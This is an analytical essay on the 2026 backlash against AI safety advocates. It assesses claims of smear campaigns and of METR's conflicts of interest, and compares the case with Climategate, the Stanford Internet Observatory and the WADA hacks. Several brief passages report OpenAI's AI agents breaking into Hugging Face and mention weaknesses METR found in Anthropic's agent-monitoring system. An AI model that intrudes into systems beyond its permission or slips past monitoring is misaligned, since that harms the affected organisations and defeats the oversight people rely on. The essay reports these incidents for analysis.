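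The accusations against Coxon began almost at once. Ough (2026) writes in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that a researcher, Parker Thayer, called the post the start of a well-funded public relations campaign to win support for Democrats' AI regulation. Thayer found that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had spread the post in its first minutes, and that these doomers shared funders with the AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn had both invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, agreed with Thayer and called it a "psy op". But that month Musk also joined Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman in endorsing the development of ways to pace AI.

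The investments are real, but the early sharing is poor evidence of planning. People who already worry about AI are the most likely to follow a safety researcher and to share the post quickly. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought that Coxon had "stumbled into" an audience ready to listen. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he points to the events of the preceding months, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026) offers another explanation, reporting that three separate opinion trackers found that Americans had turned against data centers in February and March 2026. Researchers who resigned earlier had no such public anger to draw on. These accounts don't rule out a publicity plan, but they show that the post could have spread widely without one.

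Critics also suspected a financial motive, since frightening claims about AI's power might raise the value of the companies that build it. Coxon had little to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, which he had criticized equally.

The same interview contains a better reason for caution about Coxon's testimony, which a critic could have raised without mentioning his friends or funders. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His post was therefore a report of what his colleagues believed and a prediction. Axios's headline called him a "whistleblower", which might lead readers to expect evidence of specific misconduct.

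### Model Republic's study

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project tried to find out who was driving the backlash. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and to identify dozens of accounts that had promoted the case against safety advocates. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including these four:

- effective altruism is a "doomer cult"
- AI safety belongs to the "woke left"
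- METR deserves criticism
- existing liability law can do the job of new regulation

Johnston found that each line had been around for a long time and spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. He thinks Amodei's essay probably drew attention to METR in particular.

Johnston concluded that an overlapping web of accounts with ties to the AI industry, the White House and political operatives had produced or amplified much of the discussion. He named the super PAC Leading the Future; one of its funders, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; the advocacy groups Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future; and the *All-In* podcast. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism", around the time President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

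The method cannot support all of this. Johnston chose the accounts because they were attacking safety advocates, so their attacks would naturally rise when safety advocates were in the news. Johnston also had no comparison group. Dozens of accounts that praised Coxon would presumably have posted more on the same days, as would almost any collection of accounts that discuss AI. Comparing the attacks with posts from such accounts, or with the attacking accounts' own posts on other AI subjects, could have shown whether the reaction was unusually large.

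A selected group also cannot show how much of the backlash the industry produced. That would require estimating the total number of hostile posts, or better, how many people saw them, and the share that came from accounts with industry ties. Johnston himself reports heavy posting by commentators with no known ties, including the "Health Ranger" Mike Adams, and by a few people on the left who consider talk of extinction industry hype.

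The nine categories also mix different kinds of speech. The claim that existing liability law is enough is an ordinary policy argument, and people can have good reasons to criticize METR. Counting such posts as attacks, alongside "doomer cult", may overstate the size of the hostile campaign.

Ties between accounts are also weaker evidence of coordination than payments or copied text, because people who work for the same cause often react to the same news on the same day without instructions. Model Republic, which the Midas Project publishes, found some firmer evidence in its November investigation of paid influencers. It traced links in their posts to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays people for the clicks or sign-ups they bring in. Some of the firm's campaigns promoted articles by a senior adviser at Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks. The campaigns promoted five articles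 from one news site, which had filed four of them as sponsored. They attacked "AI doomers" less often than they called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke" or defended the administration's policy on chip sales to China. The finding supports the idea that some attacks on safety advocates were paid for, but it doesn't show that anyone paid for the September backlash as a whole.

The publisher, The Midas Project, campaigns against AI companies and so has a side in this dispute. Johnston had already suggested in January, based on similarities between their posts, that someone was paying conservative influencers to oppose a bill on chip exports (Johnston (2026), *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*). His record on facts is good, since Build American AI admitted that a vendor had run accounts he helped to expose. He also concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicize AI risk, and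 that any powerful interest deserves skepticism. His findings are good evidence that people with a stake in light regulation took a prominent part in the backlash, but weak evidence that they directed it.

### The critics' own case

Two of the longest articles against the safety movement argue much as Johnston does, but from the opposite side. They trace funding and careers, note that events happened close together, and conclude that someone coordinated them.

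*INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), published by the conservative student newspaper the *Stanford Review*, alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to build support for a slowdown in AI. Wang's main evidence is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that Wang says 1,300 AI company employees signed. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organize the letter. Wang links Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through past jobs, a talk at a 2016 conference and political donations, and links Encode to it through the funders listed on Encode's website.

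Many of these connections are real, and some are relevant. Advocacy groups helped with the letter, which matters to readers who take it as a spontaneous appeal by engineers, but the letter disclosed this by naming both groups. Other details are weaker than they look. Wang notes that Page Hedley of Guidelight was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. But Hedley held that job in 2024 and 2025, and FTX collapsed in 2022. Wang also describes Jason Crawford, whose institute once employed Guidelight's other leader, as an effective altruist. Crawford is better known for promoting technological progress, and has written about how the progress movement differs from effective altruism.

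Citing the website OpenSecrets, Wang adds that two members of Congress who introduced AI bills on July 23 had accepted donations from Anthropic. The site's rankings combine donations from a company's employees with those from its political committee, and US law forbids companies from giving directly to federal candidates. The donations may still matter, but they are not evidence that Anthropic paid for legislation.

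The word "premeditated" is the least supported part of the article. The sequence began when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and Wang offers no evidence that advocates caused the break-in. The advocates may well have had proposals ready and used the opportunity, as campaigners of every kind do after an accident.

The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, argues more broadly in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) that safety groups publicize alarming incidents, donors subsidize journalists who cover them, and public fear then gives evaluators more power. The foundation is reasonable to ask who will decide what "safe" means when AI systems answer people's questions about politics, and to object that investors in AI companies also support the institutions that assess them.

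The foundation's evidence is mostly about people's associations. Its longest example is about Aviv Ovadya, who advised an OpenAI program that gave ten $100,000 grants for experiments in public participation. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to banning Trump's account or simply restoring it, such as a seven-day delay before posts appeared. The foundation calls this a model of political censorship. People can fairly criticize his proposals, but these are not evidence of whether a test of a model's hacking ability is accurate.

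The foundation says that Anthropic favors METR, that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, and that METR collaborates with the RAND Corporation, a research organization that gets more than half its money from the US government. Amodei's essay supports the first claim by naming METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. RAND does depend heavily on federal contracts. The chief executive's opinion about immigration, whatever it is, has no obvious connection to METR's tests.

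The most specific charge against Coxon came from the technology publication Pirate Wires on September 24. Its post cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. The firm represents many prominent safety advocates. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organization. If a firm was already helping him when he said this, he misled people about something they had a legitimate interest in. If he accepted help only later, after tens of millions of people had read his post, that would be much less remarkable.

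One source, who was unnamed, made the stronger claim that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another well-known safety advocate, at times that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. If so, someone at the firm probably knew about the resignation beforehand, and Lambert's account of a man stumbling into fame would be at least partly wrong. No other source is cited for the claim. Even if true, it bears on Coxon's candor and how the story spread, not on whether researchers at Anthropic really fear extinction, which Hubinger had already discussed publicly.

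### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which appeared during the same weeks, makes a much better case against METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, and said that Anthropic would start giving the evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check on the company.

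Gyges begins with personal ties, quoting a report in which METR said that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts staff from those companies. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. An auditor who had lived with or dated the people under review would normally have a conflict of interest, and so might one whose boss had done so.

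Gyges also doubts that METR is large enough to record what Anthropic does, let alone check it. METR has told reporters that it employs about 35 people, and only some of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands.

The third is money. METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, which Gyges says is worth millions of dollars. METR also has an indirect connection to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Anthropic investors. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Under its old name, Coefficient funded the organization that METR split off from. METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but Gyges reports that its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

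Finally, METR has no legal authority. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. This may be the most important objection to the bank comparison, because it would remain even if METR hired many people with no ties to the industry, though Gyges suggests it may matter least.

These arguments are strong reasons to doubt that METR could act as a regulator, but weaker reasons to disbelieve what it publishes. METR has reported unflattering findings, including vulnerabilities in Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and a fully captured evaluator would have little reason to do that. But Anthropic itself warns about AI's dangers, so an evaluator could publish alarming general conclusions without displeasing the company and still go easy on a particular failure. People who know how to test the most capable models also come from a small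 professional community, so excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might leave an evaluator with few people who could do the work.

Gyges goes too far in places. He calls Amodei's comparison a "malicious lie" and METR complicit for not correcting it, though Amodei could have just made a bad analogy. He also writes about dating and shared homes in a way that invites readers to imagine specific relationships, but he documents none. Still, he praises METR's candor and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest, and publish the result.

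### The same fact in different hands

Gyges and the Foundation for Freedom Online both mention METR's connection to RAND. Gyges, who wants a regulator with legal power, describes it as a route by which money from Anthropic's investors may have reached Anthropic's evaluator. The foundation, which fears such a regulator, says it links METR to the federal government and to officials who want to control speech. The connection cannot settle which of them is right, and by itself it doesn't show that any METR finding is wrong.

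The tests of falsehood and disguise hardly separate the two articles, since neither relies on a plainly false statement about METR or pretends to come from someone else. They differ in aim, judging by how each writer uses the facts. Gyges explains how METR's ties could affect its judgment, credits its disclosure and names a remedy. METR could not answer the remark about open borders by changing how it tests models. The remark can only make some readers dislike the person in charge, so it counts as a small reputational attack. The same article also contains the foundation's complaint about investors, which is fair criticism, so the tests have to be applied to each claim separately.

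Sacks's post similarly mixes the two. His donation figure has reasonable support, and he signed the post, but he used the donors' identity to dismiss the public's concerns about AI instead of answering them. The September backlash contains many attacks of this kind. A smear campaign requires coordination, which has been proven only for the parts of the backlash that someone demonstrably paid for.

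METR's statement about its staff's friendships also shows how disclosure can hurt the evaluator that makes it. Critics could quote the sentence because METR had written it. The damage would probably have been worse if METR had said nothing and a hostile writer had discovered the ties, but an evaluator that sees its honest admission used as an accusation may write the next one more vaguely.

### The Stanford Internet Observatory

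The Foundation for Freedom Online had made similar accusations before. Its founder, Mike Benz, was one of the main accusers of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group set up in 2019 to study the abuse of social media. The observatory's case is the closest American precedent for an attack on METR.

In 2020 the observatory and three partners, including the University of Washington, formed the Election Integrity Partnership. Its members looked for false claims about how to vote and who had won, and reported some of them to social media companies. Critics accused it of censoring Americans on the government's behalf. In 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi and others spread the claim that it had caused Twitter to label 22 million posts as misinformation. In the partnership's own report, that was roughly the number of tweets connected with the false stories its researchers had followed, as counted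 after the election. During the campaign they had flagged fewer than 5,000 links, and the platforms acted on about a third, more often with labels than removals.

The accusation was partly true. The partnership did report lawful speech to companies that could remove it, and it had contacts with a federal cybersecurity agency. People can object to officials having any part in such a process without citing the false figure. But the figure made a debatable practice look like mass censorship, and the researchers had to spend their time denying the charge.

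A House subcommittee under Jim Jordan then demanded documents from Stanford and subpoenaed the university in April 2023. America First Legal, a group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued the university and members of the observatory. Platformer reported in June 2024 that lawsuits and congressional inquiries had cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees. Alex Stamos had already stepped down as the observatory's director. Stanford did not renew Renée DiResta's contract and told other staff to look for work elsewhere.

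The partnership announced that it would not work on the 2024 election or any later one. Stanford continued its research on child safety, along with a journal and an annual conference, and the University of Washington kept studying election rumors on its own. The observatory's decline also left fewer outsiders able to check platforms' announcements about fake accounts, such as X's in 2026.

Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of the pressure, and pointed out that its founding grants were running out. Both explanations could be partly true, since donors and universities have reason to avoid a project that attracts subpoenas. Other things also made the work harder, including Twitter's decision in 2023 to end free access to its data. Nobody has measured whether more false claims about voting spread in 2024 because the partnership was gone. The case shows that a monitoring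 group can lose a line of work without a court finding that it did anything wrong. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a related lawsuit against the federal government because the plaintiffs had not shown they were entitled to sue, but the observatory's election team had already gone.

### The World Anti-Doping Agency

In 2016, Russian military intelligence attacked a different kind of monitoring body, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which kept working. That July, an investigation for WADA had found that the Russian state directed a scheme to hide its athletes' positive drug tests, and WADA had recommended barring Russia from the Olympic Games in Rio de Janeiro. In September, a group calling itself Fancy Bears' Hack Team began publishing athletes' confidential medical records from WADA's database, which it had entered through an account created for the Games.

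The records listed therapeutic use exemptions, which allow an athlete to take a banned drug for a medical condition. The first batch covered American stars, including the gymnast Simone Biles and the tennis players Serena and Venus Williams. The hackers presented the exemptions as proof of doping, although the athletes had followed the rules. WADA also warned that some of the published data did not match its records, so the leak was probably tainted as well as misleading.

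In 2018 the US Justice Department charged seven Russian intelligence officers over this and related hacking. Prosecutors said the officers wanted to retaliate against the organizations that had exposed Russian doping and to damage their credibility. The group published information about some 250 athletes from almost 30 countries and contacted about 186 reporters to promote it. The hackers used a false identity and clearly aimed to discredit their targets, even when the documents were genuine.

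Some of those documents did raise a fair question about the exemption system, because they showed that the British cyclist Bradley Wiggins had received exemptions for a powerful anti-inflammatory drug before major races. A British parliamentary committee later concluded that his team had used the drug to improve performance and had crossed an ethical line, though within the rules. Wiggins and the team denied this. The exemption system had flaws even though a Russian operation drew attention to them, but those flaws are not evidence that Biles cheated.

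WADA had to bring in forensic investigators, notify athletes and tighten access to its database. It continued its Russian inquiry, the second part of which appeared in December 2016, and kept Russia's national anti-doping agency suspended until 2018. Some athletes may have become less willing to trust WADA with their medical details, but they could not opt out of its rules and still compete internationally.

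WADA was also more secure than the Stanford observatory, because governments and the Olympic movement jointly fund it and sports federations have to follow its code. METR depends on donors and on companies that give it access voluntarily, so its position is more like the observatory's. An attacker could stop some of METR's work by making donors or companies reluctant to be associated with it, without showing that any of its findings were false.

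## The climate precedent: manufactured doubt and stolen emails

Climate scientists have faced open campaigns and hackers for much longer than AI researchers have, and their experience is better documented. Lawsuits and leaks exposed some of the planning, and pollsters were already asking Americans about global warming when the best-known attack came in November 2009.

### Doubt as a product

Decades earlier, cigarette companies had worked out this strategy of disputing the evidence, paying experts who disagreed with it, and attacking individual scientists. In 1954 the six major US manufacturers set up a research committee. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, the committee offered lucrative work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence against smoking.

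The best-known document is a 1969 proposal written at Brown & Williamson, which made Kool cigarettes. "Doubt is our product," it says, because doubt is the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. It was probably written by a marketing supervisor and a few colleagues, though SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* can only guess. The company later designed Kool advertisements with text about smoking and disease and tested them on focus groups. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch also quotes, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described an almost twenty-year-old strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Doubt is harder to disprove than a flat denial because it lasts as long as a few experts keep disagreeing.

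The Stanford historian Robert Proctor said in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) that tobacco companies were by then telling courts that everyone had always known smoking was harmful, so smokers with cancer had only themselves to blame.

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces how the strategy reached climate science. One of its main figures is Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. He helped the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds hand out research money from the late 1970s, then disputed global warming through the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank he had co-founded. Oreskes and Conway think Seitz and his allies cared less about money than about resisting government regulation, which they saw as a step toward socialism.

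In 1996 Seitz also attacked an individual scientist, Ben Santer, the lead author of a key chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarizes climate research. He accused Santer of corrupting peer review by removing expressions of doubt after governments had accepted the text. Santer had changed the chapter to answer reviewers' comments, as the panel's rules required, and the panel's leaders backed him, but he still spent months defending his honesty.

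Energy companies had begun stressing uncertainty some years before. In a 1991 plan quoted in a Senate Budget Committee document, coal and utility companies aimed to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". The fullest surviving plan is the draft *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998). Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, circulated it in April 1998 after a workshop. Its thirteen contributors included people from Exxon, Chevron and the Marshall Institute, as well as Steve Milloy, who ran a group that the cigarette maker Philip Morris had helped to create.

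They wanted to stop the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gases. They thought that arguing about its cost made the United States look selfish, but that arguing about the science did not. In their poll of 1,100 "informed Americans", 58% were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted the human role in climate change. They planned to recruit and train five scientists new to the debate, spend $600,000 on reaching the media and $5 million on a climate "data center", and supply teaching materials to schools. They defined "victory" as average citizens and the media recognizing uncertainties in climate science.

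The draft, which someone leaked to the press within weeks, doesn't prove that the industry carried out the plan. Much of it is ordinary lobbying. It states that most true climate scientists agreed with its position, and it doesn't propose smearing anyone. The deceptive part was the plan to present scientists as independent after the industry had picked and trained them.

It is hard to say how much money has gone into such work. *Influence and seepage* (Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that a network of conservative think tanks that question climate science took in nearly $1 billion a year. But that income funded everything the think tanks did, so the estimate has the same weakness as Weiss-Blatt's total for AI safety donors.

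### The theft from the University of East Anglia

The Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia keeps one of the world's main temperature records. In late 2009 hackers attacked passwords and copied emails and other files from a backup server there. On November 17, three weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, about 1,000 of the emails appeared online.

Police called the theft "sophisticated and orchestrated" and ruled out anyone at the university, according to BBC News' *Police end 'ClimateGate' inquiry* (2012). They closed the investigation in July 2012, shortly before a three-year limit on prosecution expired. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police close the investigation into ClimateGate* adds that police had no evidence that a state or a company was responsible. Nobody has identified the thieves, but the timing suggests that they wanted to affect the summit, and a second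 batch of emails appeared days before another summit in 2011.

In the most quoted email, from 1999, Phil Jones, who later ran the unit, told colleagues that he had used a "trick" of the American climate scientist Michael Mann's to "hide the decline". By "trick" he meant a neat technique, and the "decline" was in tree-ring data. Scientists use tree rings to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers, but after about 1960 the rings of some northern trees no longer matched the thermometers and seemed to show a cooling that had not happened. For a graph in a World Meteorological Organization report, Jones cut off the tree-ring data where it went wrong and joined thermometer readings on instead. Many people took the email as a confession that the world was cooling.

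Other emails looked bad even when read in full. In 2005 Jones wrote that he would rather delete a data file than hand it over under Britain's freedom of information law. In May 2008 he asked Mann to delete any emails with a colleague about the IPCC's latest report, and to get another scientist to do the same.

### What the inquiries cleared and what they faulted

A House of Commons committee reported first. UK Parliament's *Climate science 'must become more transparent'* (2010) reports the committee's view that Jones had no case to answer on dishonesty, as far as it could consider the matter, and that "trick" and "hiding the decline" were casual language. The committee also found a culture of non-disclosure at the unit and put much of the blame on the university. A panel under Ron Oxburgh then found no evidence of deliberate scientific malpractice in the unit's research, and Penn State University,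 where Mann worked, found no substance in the allegation against him, according to their reports as quoted by Skeptical Science.

The longest inquiry, led by the retired civil servant Muir Russell, examined the scientists' conduct. Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010), in *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, did not doubt the scientists' rigor and honesty. To test the charge that the unit had tampered with its temperature record, they downloaded weather station data from public sources and calculated the trend themselves. The warming appeared whichever stations they used. They did find the 1999 graph misleading, because Jones had not explained that he had cut one set of data and attached another. So the critics were right that the graph had a problem, though they had misread the email about it.

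The review was harsher on openness. There had been only four formal requests for the unit's data in 2007, two in 2008 and one in the first half of 2009. One early requester had asked for a list of the weather stations used in the temperature record. The university pointed him to large public archives that did not show which stations the unit had used. It promised the list only after an appeal, and took another six months to send it.

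In late July 2009, about 60 requests arrived in five days. Most asked for confidentiality agreements with various countries, and one sender had left in the template's instruction to insert "5 or so countries". Russell and colleagues called this an orchestrated campaign and warned that such campaigns could overwhelm a small research unit. They also thought the unit had helped to bring it about by being so unhelpful to earlier requesters. The campaign was close to flooding, though the requests were lawful and some of the material should already have been public. Russell and colleagues also found "clear incitement" to delete emails, but no evidence that anyone had tried to delete material that had already been requested.

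Critics rejected the inquiries. Montford argued in *Climategate Inquiries*, a report published by a group that campaigns against climate policy, that they were rushed, that their panels were unbalanced, and that the unit had been allowed to suggest which of its own papers the Oxburgh panel should read. The university had also set up two of the three British inquiries, so it was fair to ask how independent they were. The best answer was a separate temperature record, which let people who distrusted every inquiry check the unit's main finding. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, built it in 2011, with some of its money from a funder skeptical of climate science, and got nearly the same result as the unit.

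### The effect on public trust

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compared a national survey from autumn 2008 with one that began five weeks after the emails appeared. Between the two surveys, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell 9 points to 74%, still far above the 36% who trusted the news media.

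Most people had not heard of the emails, and about a quarter of adults had followed the story at all. Of those who had followed it, 53% said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists (12% or 13% of all adults), 43% said it had made no difference, and 5% said it had raised their trust. Among conservatives who followed the story, 80% said they trusted scientists less, compared with 9% of liberals. A strongly individualistic outlook predicted a loss of trust better than conservative politics did.

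These figures probably overstate the emails' effect. They come from fewer than 300 people who had followed the story and were judging how their own views had changed. Someone who had distrusted climate scientists for years could easily say the emails had lowered their trust. Unemployment had also risen sharply between the surveys, and Gallup had recorded a fall in concern in spring 2009, months before the theft. By May 2011, 76% of Americans trusted scientists on climate change.

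Jon Krosnick, a Stanford pollster, thought at the time that scientists were overreacting. He said in Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that Climategate has had limited impact on public perceptions* that a sharp fall in public regard for them was very unlikely. But he based this on his 30 years of experience in the field, and he allowed that regard could in theory have dropped since his 2009 survey.

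*Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (Kelly, 2014) describes how William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google searches to measure public attention. Searches for "climategate" halved every six days, falling to a tenth of their peak after 22 days. Searches about Tiger Woods's affair, which broke in the same weeks, fell about as fast. Searches for "global warming hoax" were lower in the year after the emails were stolen than in the year before. Anderegg concluded that the events had not permanently damaged public trust.

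Search data can't support that conclusion. Hope (2014), in *What Google searches can (and can't) reveal about climate skepticism*, points out that the paper itself disclaims any insight into changes of opinion. Someone who searches for "global warming hoax" may want to believe it or to see it refuted, and someone who has decided that climate scientists are liars no longer needs to search.

So both studies can be right. Most people never noticed the emails or soon forgot them, while a minority, mostly people already inclined to doubt climate science, trusted scientists less. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky described the same split in a comment reproduced in HotWhopper's *Confirming Lewandowsky more self sealed* (2014), saying that fascination with the emails grew on skeptical blogs as the public lost interest. It is less clear whether the minority's loss of trust lasted, because the survey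 that asked about the emails was conducted so soon after they appeared.

A loss of trust in one political camp can still matter when a law needs votes from that camp. The House of Representatives passed a climate bill in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate. The Copenhagen summit also failed to produce a binding treaty. However, the Senate was busy with health care, the economy was weak, and the countries at Copenhagen had serious disagreements. Nobody has shown that either outcome would have been different without the theft.

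### The Oregon Petition and the Heartland papers

In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organization, sent thousands of American scientists a petition against the Kyoto treaty. Seitz signed the cover letter as a past president of the National Academy of Sciences. The mailing included an article arguing that carbon dioxide did no harm, printed in the typeface and layout of the academy's journal, which had never published it. In an unusual public statement, the academy's council said it had nothing to do with the petition, which contradicted the academy's own expert reports.

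The mailing was partly honest. The article listed its real authors, Seitz had led the academy, and many people who signed surely agreed with the petition. But the layout gave the article the academy's credibility, even though the academy's reviewers had never seen it. The organizers eventually claimed more than 31,000 signatures, and opponents of climate policy cited them for years as proof that scientists were divided. Signing required only a science degree, so most signers had never worked on climate.

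In 2012, Peter Gleick, a water and climate researcher who led the Pacific Institute in California, deceived the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes climate science. He posed as a board member, persuaded staff to email him internal papers, and sent them anonymously to journalists. The papers the journalists received included a budget, a fundraising plan and details of payments to climate skeptics. They also included a "climate strategy" memo, which had a more damning tone and contained a line about dissuading teachers from teaching science.

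Heartland said the memo was a forgery. Gleick said he had received it anonymously in the mail and had tricked Heartland to find out whether it was real. Reporters noticed that the memo differed in style and format from the other papers and contained some errors. Nobody has publicly proved who wrote it. If it was forged, the package was a tainted leak no matter who forged it.

Gleick admitted the impersonation within a week and apologized. He had recently chaired a task force on scientific ethics for the American Geophysical Union, which made the admission more damaging. He took leave from the Pacific Institute, which reinstated him that June. Heartland lost some donors, but the genuine papers about its funding got less attention than they would have if a Heartland employee had leaked them. Heartland could talk about fraud by a climate scientist, and the disputed memo gave its supporters a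 reason to dismiss the other documents. Someone who forged a memo to expose an AI company or an industry-funded group would take the same risk, and the damage would extend to other people on the same side.

### The cost to research

Jones stepped down during the investigations and later said he had thought about suicide. Leiserowitz and colleagues report that Jones, Mann and other scientists received death threats, and Senator James Inhofe asked for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists.

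In April 2010 Virginia's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, demanded years of Mann's correspondence from his time at the University of Virginia, as part of a fraud investigation into research grants. The university fought the demand and won in the state's Supreme Court in 2012, after spending close to $600,000. The court decided that the fraud law did not let Cuccinelli demand records from a state university, so it did not need to rule on Mann's work. A conservative group sought the emails under public records law and lost in the same court in 2014.

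Mann also sued two writers who had accused him of fraud and compared him to a convicted child abuser. In 2024 a jury found that they had defamed him. It awarded him $1 from each for the harm and over $1 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to a few thousand dollars the next year. Mann said he lost grants because of the attack, but the judge found that his side had given the jury inaccurate figures about those grants. Mann is one of the most attacked scientists in the world, and even with lawyers and a decade to prepare, he could not show a large loss of research money.

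Attacks may also change what scientists are willing to write. In *Seepage* (2015), Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argued that opponents' talking points had "seeped" into climate science, even among scientists who knew they were false. They suggested several psychological causes. Scientists may understate their findings to avoid fitting opponents' stereotype of them as alarmists. They may also mistake a loud minority's view for a common one, or assume that the public has fallen for an argument and start answering it on its own terms.

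Their main example was the "pause". The planet warmed more slowly than average for about a decade after 1998, and skeptics announced that global warming had stopped. Scientists wrote more than 200 papers on the slowdown, some of which presented it as a puzzle for climate science. Lewandowsky and his coauthors thought this was odd, because temperatures always fluctuate over short periods and an earlier spell of unusually fast warming had attracted much less attention.

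Several climate scientists disagreed. Richard Betts of the UK Met Office replied that researchers had studied short-term variability well before the slowdown, and that the fast warming after 1992 needed little explanation because the cooling effect of a volcanic eruption was wearing off. In *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, Lewandowsky answered that the period he meant ran to 2007, too long for one eruption to explain, and quoted papers that treated the slowdown as a challenge to the mainstream view. Peter Thorne, an Irish climate scientist, wrote that telling scientists not to investigate the slowdown was "downright disingenuous and dangerous", in a comment quoted in *Science Police*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology.

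Betts and Thorne have a strong point, since scientists should study a surprising measurement even if their opponents noticed it first. Scientists also learned more about natural variability from the research, as Lewandowsky accepts. His better evidence is about how some papers framed the question, but the framing can't show why the scientists chose it. In 2019 he and his colleagues acknowledged that their original evidence was circumstantial. They built a computer model in which simulated scientists exchange views with contrarians who look only at the last few years of data and interpret them with a bias. The scientists still reached the right answer, but more slowly, and the simulated public stayed undecided. The model shows that seepage could happen but not that it did, because the modelers chose how the contrarians behave and how much the scientists listen to them.

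The evidence on records requests is more direct. In a 2018 study that Lewandowsky and colleagues summarize, Ley interviewed scientists who had received such requests. All had changed how they communicated. Many censored themselves, some switched to phone calls, and a minority felt less able to express research ideas. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M, said he suspected that public attacks made him water down what he said. People can be wrong about their own motives, and interviews with those who got requests can't show how common the problem is. But switching from email to phone calls is a concrete change that leaves a poorer record for later investigators. An AI evaluator whose staff stopped writing down their doubts about a model would lose evidence it might need after an accident.

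### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Critics accused climate scientists of exaggerating to win grants, but the scientists did not sell the hazard they studied. Jones had no stake in coal, and the companies that did were mostly on the other side of the argument. Anthropic's leaders, by contrast, warn about a technology their own company sells, and they would have to follow the rules they propose, so it is reasonable to ask whether their warnings are partly marketing or a way to burden competitors. AI companies' money is also on both sides of the policy debate, since the president of OpenAI helped fund Leading the Future, which opposes much of the regulation that safety advocates want.

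Around 97% of climate specialists agree that humans are warming the planet, according to the studies that Lewandowsky and colleagues cite, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement about how likely a catastrophe is or how soon one might come. Tobacco companies deceived people by calling a well-supported finding uncertain, whereas a critic who calls forecasts of AI catastrophe uncertain is correct. Comparing that critic to a tobacco lobbyist would attack the person instead of answering the argument, unless there were evidence that the critic was secretly paid or knowingly made false claims.

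The biggest difference is probably that outsiders can check climate measurements. Thousands of weather stations record temperatures, several groups compile the readings, and Russell's team could rerun the analysis from public data. AI safety has no such record. If someone accused METR and Redwood Research of making up their findings about the break-in at Hugging Face, outsiders would have no public data to repeat the work with, and clearing the two organizations' names would depend on whether OpenAI was willing to open its logs.

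## The vaccine precedent: altered leaks, covert campaigns and falling uptake

Researchers have been able to follow lost trust further toward actual harm with vaccines than with climate science. Polls about climate scientists recorded only what people said. When parents stop trusting a vaccine, or the people who give it, they refuse doses, and health services count the doses and, later, the children who fall ill. But the best-known collapses in vaccination had very different causes, including a dishonest doctor, a spy agency's ruse and a real side effect, so attributing them all to disinformation would greatly exaggerate what attackers have achieved.

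### Stolen emails from Europe's drug regulator

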